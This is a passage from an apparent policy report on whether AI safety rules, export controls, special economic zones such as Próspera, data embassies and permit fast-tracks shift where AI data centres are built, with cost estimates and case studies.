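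Most countries showed no clear response to the law. The increase in data centres was concentrated in countries whose industries sell more directly to consumers and so presumably handle more personal data. If the law caused the increase, these countries would have had about 22% fewer data centres without it.

Governments often pass such laws alongside other digital policies, so something else could have attracted the data centres. Kässi and Lehdonvirta offer three pieces of evidence against this. The countries that adopted strict laws were not already pulling ahead of the others, and stricter laws were followed by larger increases. Cryptocurrency mines, which handle no personal data, did not respond to the laws, although a general drive to attract data centres might well have attracted mines too. This evidence does not prove that the laws were responsible, but together it makes a reasonable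 case.

The main result is less certain than the table suggests. Comparing several groups of countries may turn up an effect in one of them by chance. When Kässi and Lehdonvirta corrected for this, the result for consumer-oriented economies was no longer significant. It became significant again when they limited the influence of extreme values, so a few countries with exceptional building years affect whether the result is significant.

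They also found no sign that the new data centres drew capacity away from neighbouring countries. Their test could not detect losses further away, but they consider these unlikely because users would notice the delay. That seems too confident, because many kinds of processing can tolerate a delay of a tenth of a second. Some of the new data centres may well have replaced capacity in the United States.

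The evidence that cheap electricity strengthens the effect is weaker. Kässi and Lehdonvirta had no electricity prices for the comparison, so they used each country's electricity generation in 2010 instead. Countries that generate a lot of electricity also tend to have large economies, which could explain the stronger response just as well.

### Why the rule attracts computing

A data-transfer law applies to a company based on whose data it handles, so a bank with French customers can't escape French rules by moving its servers to a less strict country. The easiest way to comply is to process the data in Europe, which gives the bank a reason to use a data centre there.

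Kässi and Lehdonvirta describe this with a simple model in which the law requires companies to do a certain share of their computing locally. If local computing costs more, the average price becomes:

average price = remote price + required local share × (local price − remote price)

Companies use less computing overall because the price is higher, but the rule requires a larger share of it to be local. Suppose that remote computing costs $1 a unit, local computing costs $1.20, and each 1% rise in the average price reduces total use by about 2%. If the required local share goes from 20% to 40%, the average price rises from $1.04 to $1.08. Total computing falls by about 7%, while local computing grows by about 85%. With the other assumptions unchanged, the tighter rule would reduce local computing only if local computing cost more than about four and a half times as much as remote.

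Lokshin estimates that production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries, which suggests that most places are far below that limit. But a small country may not have enough demand to justify building a data centre. Companies there would have to pay more or do without some services, and the country would gain no data centres in return.

A safety rule would attract computing in the same way if complying required a local data centre and was the only way for a company to get something it wanted, usually access to customers. Few of the safety rules that governments have discussed meet both conditions.

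| Safety rule | How a company can comply | Likely effect on where computing goes |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model before selling it in the country | Run the tests anywhere | Little or none |
| Report serious incidents to the regulator | Send the report from anywhere | Little or none |
| Run AI for hospitals or power grids only at sites local inspectors can visit | Use a data centre in the country | Brings inference in |
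| Keep the most dangerous models in secure sites in the developer's home country | Use approved domestic data centres | Brings training and storage home |
| Meet a security standard at every data centre in the country | Upgrade the site or build abroad | May push new sites out |

Brazil, for example, could require any AI system that helps run its power grid to operate from a site in Brazil that its inspectors have approved. An AI company that wanted the contract would need a Brazilian data centre. The rule would bring in some inference, but probably no large training runs, because the developer could train the model elsewhere and copy it to Brazil. Kässi and Lehdonvirta make a similar point about data-transfer laws, which can increase the number of local data centres while leaving a country dependent on foreign sites for the most advanced AI.

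Local requirements also increase the risk of theft, because each extra copy of a model gives thieves another place to steal it from. A rule that keeps the most dangerous models at a few secure sites avoids this problem, but only the developer's home country is in a good position to impose it.

### Why Chinese developers trained abroad

Export controls provide the clearest recent case of rules pushing AI computing abroad. In April 2025, the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance then did more and more of their training in Southeast Asia, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a syndicated Financial Times report. DeepSeek, another leading developer, kept its training in China. It had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the controls and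 was working closely with Huawei on Chinese ones.

The companies moved their training runs without moving chips or building anything, typically by leasing data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and operated. A tenant can change countries much faster than an operator can if a suitable data centre already exists, and Johor had plenty of new ones. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, cites an estimate that contracted data-centre capacity in Johor grew from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts.

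Renting was generally lawful because American export controls covered shipments of chips but not their remote use. The Biden administration had written a broader rule that would have limited renting, but the Trump administration withdrew it before it was due to take effect in May 2025. Caijing notes that companies on American blacklists still needed permission, and that lying to an operator about who controlled a customer was illegal.

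China's own rules also influenced where the work went. In December 2025, the Trump administration said it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than the H20, but Chinese authorities asked large technology companies to consider domestic chips first, as Asia Times reported. Chinese law also stops the companies from sending private data abroad, so any training that used such data to customise a model for a Chinese client had to stay in China. American chip controls pushed some training out of China while a Chinese data rule kept some in, much as Kässi and Lehdonvirta's model would predict.

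The arrangement began to attract attention in Washington as Chinese models improved. In July 2026, White House official Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of training its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand to get around the controls. By August, the Commerce Department was reportedly investigating how Chinese companies obtained advanced chips and computing power through third countries. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) describes companies hurrying to book capacity in early November because they expected new restrictions.

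The licensing rule took effect on November 19. Garcia Herrero (2026) explains in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world that serve Chinese companies, with a threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. A Chinese developer therefore can't avoid the rule by moving from Malaysia to a country the United States has not singled out.

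It is too early to measure the effects, but companies expect them to be large. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot's plans, who say the gap between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of 2026 but may now have to wait until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Chip restrictions are only part of the reason, as Z.AI was already behind schedule, partly because American companies had become better at stopping others from training on their models' answers.

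The rule is also affecting the host countries. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that Nvidia told local partners it was temporarily suspending shipments. According to The Business Times, some Asian operators have approached American customers to replace the Chinese ones. Part of Southeast Asia's appeal was its willingness to do business with both sides, as Wen (2026) points out in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, but doing so is now much harder.

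This episode is weak evidence that safety rules would drive AI companies away. The chip controls denied Chinese developers chips they badly needed, and no advantage of staying in China could make up for that. Rules requiring developers to test models or secure a building would not cut off their access to chips. The episode does show that developers can move training quickly when they have a strong enough reason and someone else owns the data centre.

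### Threats to leave over AI laws

AI companies have sometimes warned that safety laws would make them leave. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later, he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company later opened several offices in the EU, and in 2025 signed the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI.

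Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a similar warning about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety measures for the largest models. He wrote that it could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, replied that it would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever the company was based. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so neither claim was tested. California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025.

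These warnings were about customers and staff, and neither company said in its statement that a data centre would move. Companies also have an obvious interest in sounding ready to move while politicians are still writing a law. Meta did act on its complaints in 2024, withholding some of its new models from the EU and blaming unpredictable regulation, although the main dispute was over its use of personal data. It did not need to move any servers to do so.

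The AI Act and SB 53 would be poor tests of the haven argument even if someone tracked every data centre. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that offer a model in the EU, and SB 53 applies to developers of very large models. Neither set of duties depends on where the developer trained the model, so a company couldn't avoid them by moving a data centre. If every data centre stayed put, that would be little evidence of how companies would respond to a costly rule on the data centres themselves.

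California is an especially bad place to test whether strict rules drive computing away. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco but use huge data centres in Texas and Indiana, where land and power were easier to get. California can regulate the companies even though it doesn't host most of the chips.

### What a safety rule costs compared with a tax break

The Carnegie model makes it possible to estimate how expensive a rule on buildings would have to be before it mattered. Its 100-megawatt American data centre is worth about $10 billion over twelve years. Suppose that a state requires the owner to spend $10 million a year on security staff, inspections and reports. At the model's discount rate of 6%, the present value of that spending is:

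$10 million × (1 − 1.06⁻¹²) ÷ 0.06 ≈ $84 million

The table adds a three-month security review before opening and compares both with a typical package of state tax incentives.

| Change to the data centre | Loss of life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| Rule costing $10 million a year | $84 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Both | About $262 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |

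A tax break of this size would cover the yearly cost of the rule four times over. It would still be worth having if the rule cost up to $40 million a year, or if the review took a little under six months. With a three-month review, the break-even cost of the rule falls to about $19 million a year. Because delay is so expensive, officials who want to keep the data centre should worry more about a slow review than about the number of inspections.

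The cost of a review also depends on its timing. If the chips had already arrived, leaving them idle would cost roughly another $125 million, and the total delay would cost almost as much as losing the tax incentives. A review while the builders were still pouring concrete might cost almost nothing.

A state can't rely on its tax break to keep projects, though, because most of its competitors offer one too. If two neighbouring states had equally fast grids and similar tax incentives, building in the one with both safety requirements would cost $262 million more. That difference could easily decide where a company builds, as in the New York counties. A national rule would be harder to avoid, because a company that left the United States for a country where projects take 18 months longer would save $262 million but lose $877 million.

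The size of the data centre also affects the comparison. If the rule cost $10 million a year regardless of size, that would be less than 0.1% of the value of a one-gigawatt site but about 8% of the value of a ten-megawatt one. A government could exempt small sites to avoid driving them away. It would lose little oversight of the largest training runs, but it might leave much inference unsupervised.

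### Rules that cost the same at every site

A rule tied to the developer or the market gives a company less reason to build elsewhere than a rule tied to the site, because the company has to pay wherever it builds. Suppose a developer is choosing between site A, worth $10 billion, and site B in another country, worth $9.8 billion, and a safety rule would cost it $262 million. If the rule applied only at site A, site B would be worth $62 million more, but if the developer had to pay at either site, site A would still be worth $200 million more.

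| Rule | Value of site A | Value of site B | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $10.000 billion | $9.800 billion | A |
| Rule on data centres in A's country | $9.738 billion | $9.800 billion | B |
| Rule on the developer, wherever it builds | $9.738 billion | $9.538 billion | A |

The rule on data centres leads the developer to choose the worse site. The rule on the developer costs just as much but leaves the $200 million difference between the sites unchanged, so the developer has no reason to move. A rule for everyone who sells in a large market has the same effect, as long as the developer wants to keep selling there.

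The developer could still avoid such a rule, but building elsewhere would not be enough. To escape a market rule, it would have to stop selling in that market. This might be worthwhile in a small country with demanding rules, but it would be very expensive in the EU or the United States. To escape its home country's rules, it would have to move its headquarters, and perhaps its managers and researchers.

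A rule on developers can also shift computing indirectly. If the United States imposed an expensive testing requirement on American developers alone, foreign rivals could undercut them on price and win some of their customers. The American companies might then build less computing capacity, while their rivals built more abroad. A market rule avoids this within the market it covers, because foreign and domestic developers must meet the same requirement.

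These costs also won't be exactly equal in practice. A developer might find it cheaper to pass its home government's inspections at a domestic site than at one abroad, where the inspectors would need the host's permission. In that case, the rule would give the developer a small reason to build at home.

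## What happens to a country's rules inside a special economic zone?

A government that fears losing data centres to countries with lighter rules can relax its own rules in one area, called a special economic zone, rather than nationwide. *Special Economic Zones*, a chapter of the 2019 investment report by UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development agency, counted nearly 5,400 zones in 147 economies. By its definition, a zone has a clear boundary, infrastructure support and different rules from the rest of the country. Britain's AI Growth Zones don't qualify because they have no separate rules.

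### Three kinds of zone

Most zones change only tax and customs rules. In Malaysia's free industrial zones, factories can import parts without paying duty, but they need official approval to send their products elsewhere in Malaysia. A data centre in a zone like this might save money on servers, but it would have to follow the same safety rules as any other data centre in the country.

Other zones relax particular regulations, most often on labour. Bangladesh, for example, long kept ordinary trade unions out of its export zones and allowed only workers' associations with fewer rights. A government could similarly exempt data centres in a zone from a safety rule while keeping its other laws in force there.

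A few zones have their own courts or laws. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone for banks and other companies, writes its own civil and commercial law and has English-language common-law courts. The criminal law of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) still applies there. A UAE law that made it a crime to run an untested AI model would therefore apply in the zone, but a duty to report incidents might not if the courts treated it as commercial law.

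Próspera, a zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, went further. ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025), a ruling in the investors' case against Honduras, describes the zone's legal structure. The constitution kept national law in force for sovereignty, justice, defence, foreign relations, elections and identity documents. Próspera's charter provided for its own police, intelligence service, prosecutors and prisons, and sent disputes to a private arbitration company registered in Texas. A Honduran law on testing AI models would not clearly have fallen under any of the subjects reserved for the state.

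| Kind of zone | Example | What changes | Would a national AI safety rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax and customs | Malaysia's free industrial zones | Duties and some taxes | Yes |
| Relaxed regulation | Bangladesh's export zones | Particular rules, such as those on unions | Yes, unless the government exempts the zone |
| Separate law or courts | Dubai International Financial Centre | Civil and commercial law | If it is criminal law, and otherwise perhaps not |
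| Separate law or courts | Próspera, Honduras | Most law outside a reserved list | Doubtful |

### Do zones attract investment?

Governments keep creating zones even though many disappoint. More than a thousand opened in the five years before UNCTAD's count. In its 2019 survey, more than a third of the 114 national investment agencies that responded said their country's zones were partly or largely vacant. These agencies' job is to promote investment, so they had little reason to exaggerate the vacancies.

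Where zones do speed up growth, the effect usually fades. UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2019* found that most zones grow at about the same rate as the national economy once companies have finished building. *Toward Economically Dynamic Special Economic Zones in Emerging Countries* (Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong, 2019) also found that growth was hard to sustain, though large zones and those near big markets did better. Because many zones publish no reliable figures, the researchers used satellite measurements of light at night to estimate economic activity in zones in 22 countries.

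Night lights would be a poor way to judge a data-centre zone, because a building full of AI chips can use as much electricity as a city and still look dark from above. But the finding about big markets fits the United States, where AI companies mostly build near cities.

China's special economic zones are the best-known success. In *The economic impact of Special Economic Zones* (2013), Wang compared Chinese municipalities that received zones early with those that received them later. This is fairer than comparing them with places that never had one, because the government eventually chose both groups. Zones increased foreign investment without crowding out domestic investment, and wages rose by more than the cost of living. The later zones brought smaller benefits and did more to draw companies away from other places.

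China's early zones offered foreign companies freedoms they could hardly get elsewhere in the country. A data-centre zone in an open economy has less to offer, unless it provides something scarce. UNCTAD's review of earlier research lists infrastructure, skills and quick administration among the factors that make zones succeed. For AI companies, the most valuable of these would be a fast grid connection. A zone that offered only lower taxes would compete with thousands of others.

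### Standards inside the zones

Critics argue that zones weaken a country's rules, and UNCTAD's account partly supports them. It reports that jobs are insecure and unions are discouraged in some export zones, although jobs there are often formal and relatively well paid. Even where national health and safety law applied in full, officials often enforced it less strictly because they did not want to disrupt business. A country's AI safety rules might therefore apply inside a zone without anyone checking compliance.

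The way governments run zones makes this more likely. In many countries, a single zone authority plans the zone, issues permits, handles environmental assessments and enforces standards. Its staff may be reluctant to punish the companies they are supposed to attract. Private developers also built and ran an estimated 62% of zones in developing and transition countries in 2008, up from 25% in the 1980s. In Georgia, Serbia and Uruguay, private developers decide which companies to admit. If a data-centre zone worked this way, the developer would lose rent whenever it turned away a suspicious tenant.

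UNCTAD is more optimistic about newer zones. It argues that lax social and environmental rules no longer attract investors, especially in industries that worry about their reputation. More than half of the zones in one of its surveys had environmental policies. But a written policy is weak evidence of good practice in places where the usual problem is enforcement, and zones with good policies may have been more willing to answer the survey. The research on polluting industries also suggests that light rules still attract some companies that can move easily.

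Governments can also use zones to try out better rules. In 1987, Shenzhen, one of China's first zones, auctioned the right to use a plot of land, which the national constitution did not yet allow. China amended its constitution the following year. UNCTAD points out that governments often start with a zone when they can't get a reform through nationally. They could do the same with a demanding safety rule. In 2023, the Dubai centre introduced its own rules for companies whose AI systems process personal data, including a duty to tell people that they are dealing with such a system.

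Zones also often attach conditions to their benefits. Djibouti requires investors to fill at least 30% of their jobs with local people by the end of the first year and 70% after five years. Nepal requires companies in its zones to export at least 75% of what they produce. Officials could require a data centre to report its largest training runs. They would have only a few large buildings to watch, and zone authorities usually have staff on site.

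Whether a zone weakens or strengthens a safety rule probably depends most on who enforces the rule. An inspector who answers to a national AI regulator has less reason to be lenient with a company than one who answers to the zone's administrators.

### Zones in American states

American states have zones too, but most only reduce taxes. Oregon's enterprise zones, for example, exempt new business property from local property tax for several years. Data centres, including Meta's in Crook County, have used them heavily. According to AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026), the county gave up $29 million of local revenue to corporate property-tax exemptions in 2024, while Meta had given the county's school district about $2 million over the previous decade.

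The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants to slow data-centre construction, says states should exclude data centres from existing special economic zone laws, mostly for financial reasons. It argues that a finished site may employ only a few dozen people, and that states lose between 52 and 70 cents of each dollar they spend on sales-tax exemptions for data centres. Georgia's own evaluation found a larger loss, of about 91 cents.

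AI Now's claim that the promised economic development never appears is less convincing, because data centres pay a large share of local taxes in some Virginia counties. Its proposal would also leave a state's other data-centre tax breaks in place unless legislators repealed them separately. But the proposal makes sense where legislators created a zone to bring jobs to a poor area and a data centre with few workers now takes most of the benefit.

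A 2025 West Virginia law goes beyond tax breaks. It lets the state certify special districts for large data centres and their power plants, where counties and cities cannot enforce their own zoning or noise rules. Companies that build there avoid the kind of local ban that has spread across the Midwest and South. The districts weaken local governments' leverage over data centres, but they don't change federal law, and the state can still regulate them. They therefore do little to stop Congress or a state legislature from passing an AI safety rule.

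### How Honduras became bound by its promise

Companies that spend billions of dollars on a site want to know that its rules will last, so some governments promise, in a law or a contract, not to change them for a set period. This promise is called a stabilisation clause. Honduras is an example of what can happen when a later government breaks one.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Congress creates a first type of charter zone |
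| October 2012 | The Supreme Court strikes it down |
| 2013 | Congress amends the constitution and creates a new type, called a ZEDE |
| December 2017 | Officials register the zone later named Próspera |
| March 2021 | Próspera's American developer signs a stability agreement |
| April 2022 | A new government repeals the ZEDE law |
| December 2022 | The developer and two related companies start an arbitration case |
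| September 2024 | The Supreme Court rules that the zones were unconstitutional from the beginning |

The zones were controversial from the start. After the 2012 ruling, Congress removed the four judges who had opposed the first version, according to *Honduras* (2026), a Tercera Información article strongly critical of the zones. The Supreme Court upheld the new version in 2014. By then, investors could have seen that the zones' legal position depended on who was in power, which may be why Próspera's developer wanted a stability agreement.

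That agreement was to last until January 15, 2064, or until ten years after a repeal of the ZEDE law, whichever came first. The law also provided that, if Congress repealed it, it would stay in force for existing investors for at least ten years. On these terms, Próspera would keep its rights until April 2032, during the third presidential term after the one in which the parties signed. The zone's own Technical Secretary signed for the Honduran side, and Honduras denies that the agreement binds the country.

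The dispute went to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body whose tribunals hear foreign investors' claims against governments. The companies rely on the stability agreement and on a trade treaty between the United States, Central American countries and the Dominican Republic. One of their arguments, according to Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now*, is that Honduras in effect expropriated them. They originally sought close to $10.8 billion, according to Reuters' *Honduras moves to exit World Bank arbitration body* (2024). That was nearly a third of what the Honduran economy produced in 2023. By January 2026, they had reduced the claim to $1.63 billion, as Mealey's *Island City Investors Want Honduras To 'See Reason' Or Pay $1.63 Billion* (2026) reported.

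Honduras first argued that the companies should have gone to its own courts. The tribunal accepted that a 1988 Honduran law validly required this. But before investors can start arbitration, the trade treaty makes them give up their right to sue in local courts, and the tribunal concluded that Honduras had waived the older requirement by agreeing to the treaty. Honduras then raised further objections, including that Próspera was never properly established and that the country's essential security interests were at stake. In ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), the tribunal refused to deal with these separately and will hear them with the main case. It has not decided whether Honduras owes anything.

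Honduras also withdrew from ICSID, effective August 2024, but the case continued because the companies had filed it before then. A new president, Nasry Asfura, signed the ICSID convention again on March 6, 2026, to reassure investors. Civil society and Indigenous groups objected that the arbitration system puts foreign capital ahead of people's rights, according to IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026). Membership took effect on August 16, according to Mason's *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court* (2026).

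*Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) describes the zones as still legally void. Yet Próspera continues to operate, and in September 2026 it announced that it had appointed its own civil prosecutor. *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE* (Sarmiento, 2026) reports that the state's lawyers were considering legal action but had not ruled out a settlement. Within days, they had filed a complaint against two people linked to Próspera, and the zone responded by asking for talks, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). Two years after the Supreme Court's ruling, Honduras had still not managed to apply its ordinary law in Próspera, which began with 188 acres.

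### What a stability promise could do to a safety rule

An investment tribunal normally awards money and does not cancel a country's laws. A host could therefore still pass an AI safety rule after promising stability, but it might have to compensate the companies affected. Suppose that the rule costs a 100-megawatt data centre $10 million a year and the promise has ten years left. At the Carnegie model's discount rate of 6%, full compensation would be:

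$10 million × (1 − 1.06⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.06 ≈ $74 million

A rich country could afford that for one site, but the owners of ten gigawatts of data centres with the same promise might claim $7.4 billion if costs rose in proportion to size. Halting a model could cost more per site. Shutting down the 100-megawatt site for a month when it was new would cost nearly $200 million in revenue, and officials might hesitate to give the order if they expected a claim for that amount.

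Such claims have rarely involved zones. UNCTAD searched more than 900 known treaty cases between investors and governments and found 11 that did. In seven, the investor complained about losing benefits such as tax breaks, and in four about new restrictions, charges or requirements. Investors had won four cases and governments three, two had been settled, and two were still pending. In *Bogdanov v. Moldova*, which is close to the kind of case an AI safety rule might provoke, the investor argued that new environmental requirements broke a stabilisation clause in the country's zone law.

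The number of cases probably understates the effect of these promises, because a government that drops a rule to avoid a dispute isn't counted. Some disputes also stay confidential, and companies can bring claims under a contract instead of a treaty.

A host country can avoid much of the problem by promising less. It could freeze a data centre's tax rate for ten years while stating that safety and security rules may change at any time. Próspera's agreement, by contrast, covered law and policy in general. An exception for essential security, like the one Honduras is relying on, might also protect a rule against dangerous AI. But a government is in a stronger position if it exempts such rules in its original promise than if it has to prove to a tribunal years later that the security exception covers them.

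### Data embassies

A host can also agree to let another country's law govern a data centre on its territory, known as a data embassy. Estonia and Luxembourg created the first under a 2017 agreement, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. Estonia keeps copies of important government records in a Luxembourg data centre so that it can keep functioning after a cyberattack or an invasion. Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part of the building without permission.

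The site remains Luxembourg's territory, just as an ordinary embassy remains part of the country where it stands. Luxembourg has only promised not to use some of its powers there. This carries little risk for Luxembourg, because backup copies of government records are unlikely to hurt anyone in the country. Exempting a commercial data centre that trains powerful AI models would be much riskier.

Saudi Arabia has proposed applying the idea to commercial computing. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law on April 14, 2025, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). O'Connell points out in *KSA* that the draft mentions AI only in its title and covers data-centre services in general. The draft would create three types of hub.

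In a Private Hub, a foreign government, called the guest country, would be the data centre's only operator, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). This arrangement is closest to Estonia's. If France had a Private Hub near Riyadh, French officials could inspect the servers and switch them off much as they could in Paris.

A private company would run an Extended Hub, and the guest country and Saudi Arabia would share oversight. If France were the guest country, its regulators could give the operator orders under French law, but they might need help if it refused. Introl's *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation* lists the role of Saudi courts in these hubs among the questions the draft leaves open.

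Virtual Hubs would be open to individual customers. A provider approved by the Saudi regulator would host a foreign customer's systems under the law of the customer's home country, and that country would be responsible for enforcing it, according to TransPerfect Legal's *Saudi Arabia's Global AI Hub Law*. A German hospital could rent servers in Riyadh and have German law apply to its data and software. Germany could fine the hospital for breaking a safety rule, but German police could not enter the data center by force.

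| Type of hub | Who runs it | Who could enforce a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Private | The guest country's government | The guest country, with its own staff on site |
| Extended | A private operator | The guest country through the operator, perhaps with help from Saudi courts |
| Virtual | A provider approved by Saudi Arabia | The customer's home country through the customer, with Saudi help to enter the site |

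In all three cases, Saudi Arabia would still control the electricity supply. It could shut down a hub in an emergency, but doing so might break an international agreement.

These arrangements could extend a country's safety rules to data centres abroad, if it has such rules. If the guest country did not require companies to report AI incidents, a hub under its law might not have to report them, even if Saudi Arabia later required everyone else to. Companies might then look for a lenient home country, as shipowners do when they register ships in Panama or Liberia. Saudi Arabia could prevent this by accepting only countries with adequate safety rules, or by applying a few of its own rules at every hub.

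The draft is not known to have become law. The consultation closed on May 14, 2025, and the final text was still unpublished that December. The article *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (June 2026) describes the draft as still under review. The summary of DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (July 2026) lists new Saudi AI policies and consultations and does not include the hub law, although the list concentrates on measures issued since March.

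The delay may be partly because Saudi Arabia no longer needs the law as much. Computer Weekly reported that some analysts had thought embassy status would help the country get American chips that export controls kept it from buying. But in May 2025, the United States dropped planned controls on these sales, and Nvidia announced a deal to supply 18,000 chips to a Saudi state-owned company. A data embassy that served Chinese companies would still need an American licence for its chips under the November 2026 rule.

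### Do light AI rules attract data centres?

A few governments have advertised light AI rules, and Argentina is the clearest example. In 2024, Demian Reidel, who was then chief economic adviser to President Javier Milei, argued that heavy regulation was holding back AI in Europe and that Argentina could become the world's fourth AI hub. In October 2025, OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy announced a letter of intent for a data centre in Argentina worth as much as $25 billion, with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts.

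A letter of intent does not oblige anyone to build, so it is weak evidence that Argentina's approach works. The project was meant to use an Argentine incentive scheme for large investments, which lowers taxes, freezes tax, customs and currency rules for 30 years, and allows companies to take disputes to international arbitration. Patagonia also has strong winds and a cool climate. Even if the data centre opens, these other attractions mean nobody will be able to tell how much the promise of light AI regulation contributed.

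The scheme's promise is narrower than Próspera's. It covers only tax, customs and currency rules, so it would not cover a future Argentine law on testing AI models. Investors might still challenge such a law, but they would have a harder case to make.

Japan has also presented itself as friendly to AI. Its 2025 AI law contains no fines, and the government says it wants Japan to be the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. However, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle all announced big expansions of their Japanese data centres in early 2024, more than a year before the law passed. They may have expected light rules, but Japan's large market, subsidies and many corporate customers were reason enough to build.

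Próspera offered more regulatory freedom than either country. Companies there could choose which of several countries' regulations to follow, or propose their own. This attracted some medical start-ups, including Minicircle, which offered an experimental gene therapy. A clinic needs only a few rooms and customers willing to fly in, but a large AI data centre needs far more electricity than Roatán's small island grid could provide. Light rules alone would not have been enough to attract one.

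A lenient host also helps an AI company less than it helps a clinic. Patients travel to the clinic, so they are treated under the zone's rules, but a developer that trained its model in Argentina would still have to follow the AI Act to sell it in the EU.

Light rules would matter more if other countries began to regulate the data centres themselves, for example by requiring a long security review before each large site could open. Even then, a host country that didn't require the review would have to supply power and chips on time.

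## Can faster permits be exchanged for safety commitments?

Argentina has tried to attract AI companies by promising to regulate them lightly. A government could instead offer them faster permits and grid connections in exchange for safety commitments. Because delays are expensive, companies might agree to a lot in order to open sooner. The United States briefly tried this in 2025.

### How much a government can ask for

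In the Carnegie model, opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt American data centre $543 million. If a fast track would save that year and the company had no better option, it should accept any conditions that cost less than $543 million over the life of the site. More generally:

most a government can ask = value of the site with the fast track − value of the company's best alternative

The table assumes that the alternative site has no safety conditions and is otherwise just as good. The last column spreads the cost over twelve years at the model's discount rate of 6%.

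| When the alternative site would open | Most the conditions could cost | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| A year later | $543 million | $65 million |
| Six months later | $353 million | $42 million |
| Three months later | $178 million | $21 million |
| At the same time | Nothing | Nothing |

If a neighbouring state issues permits just as quickly and asks for nothing in return, a government can seek safety commitments only in exchange for its other advantages, such as cheaper power. The conditions can also cause delays that reduce the time saved by a faster permit. If the alternative site would open six months later but the safety review takes three months, the company gains only three months, and the most the other conditions could cost falls from $42 million to about $21 million a year.

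Companies will also discount a promise of faster permits if they doubt it. If a company thinks the fast track has a 50% chance of saving a year, the offer is worth about $270 million to it. Much of the delay may come from things a federal agency doesn't control, such as county zoning or a late turbine.

Foreign competition further limits what the American government can ask for in exchange for faster permits. In the Carnegie ranking, a data centre in the UAE is worth about $350 million more than one in the United States. If an American fast track saved nine months, and that were worth around $450 million, the government could attach conditions costing about $100 million, or $12 million a year, before the UAE became more attractive again. The United States could ask for more if it required the same commitments before licensing chip exports to the UAE.

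### The lease terms of Executive Order 14141

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. The order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), told the Defense and Energy Departments to each find at least three sites, if possible, that they could lease to companies for "frontier AI data centers", meaning data centres able to develop a model that roughly matched or surpassed the best of its time in either performance or the computing resources used to develop it.

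Companies would compete for the sites and own the data centres they built. Agencies would aim to issue all construction permits by the end of 2025, so that the data centres could run at full capacity by the end of 2027. In return, the departments were to write a long list of conditions into the leases, including these:

| Subject | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|
| Security | Follow official standards for protecting the site, its equipment and its data, including model weights |
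| Model evaluation | Sign an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute to help it evaluate models developed, modified, run or stored at the site |
| Investors | Report who finances the site and the models, and limit the role of anyone the departments consider a security risk |
| National security | Join regular assessments of the models and offer them to the government at market rates or better |
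| Electricity | Obtain enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour |
| Costs | Pay for environmental reviews, power lines, eventual removal of the data centre and the market value of the land |

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them has the model. The AI Safety Institute was a small government body that tested advanced models. The government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

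The evaluation term was unusually broad for a condition on a building. It also covered models that were only run or stored at the site, so a developer could not avoid it by training a model elsewhere. But the institute would have had no power to stop a release. The agreement was for assessing risks, and the order set no consequences for a model that did badly.

The term also applied to the data centre's owner or operator, which might not be the company that made the model. An operator with tenants would have had to put a similar duty into its rental contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in August 2024 to let the institute test their models, so the lease would have added little to their obligations. It would have mattered more for developers without such an agreement.

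No company appears to have signed a lease on these terms. The departments were supposed to choose the winners by June 30, 2025, but the Energy Department did not name its four preferred sites until July 24, the day after President Trump revoked the order.

Companies might not have found the offer very attractive anyway. Building on federal land would have triggered federal environmental review, and the clean-power condition would have ruled out the ordinary gas turbines that many developers use to avoid waiting for a grid connection. A company that could build on private land in Texas with its own gas plant might have lost more time than it gained by accepting the lease.

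### Special Compute Zones

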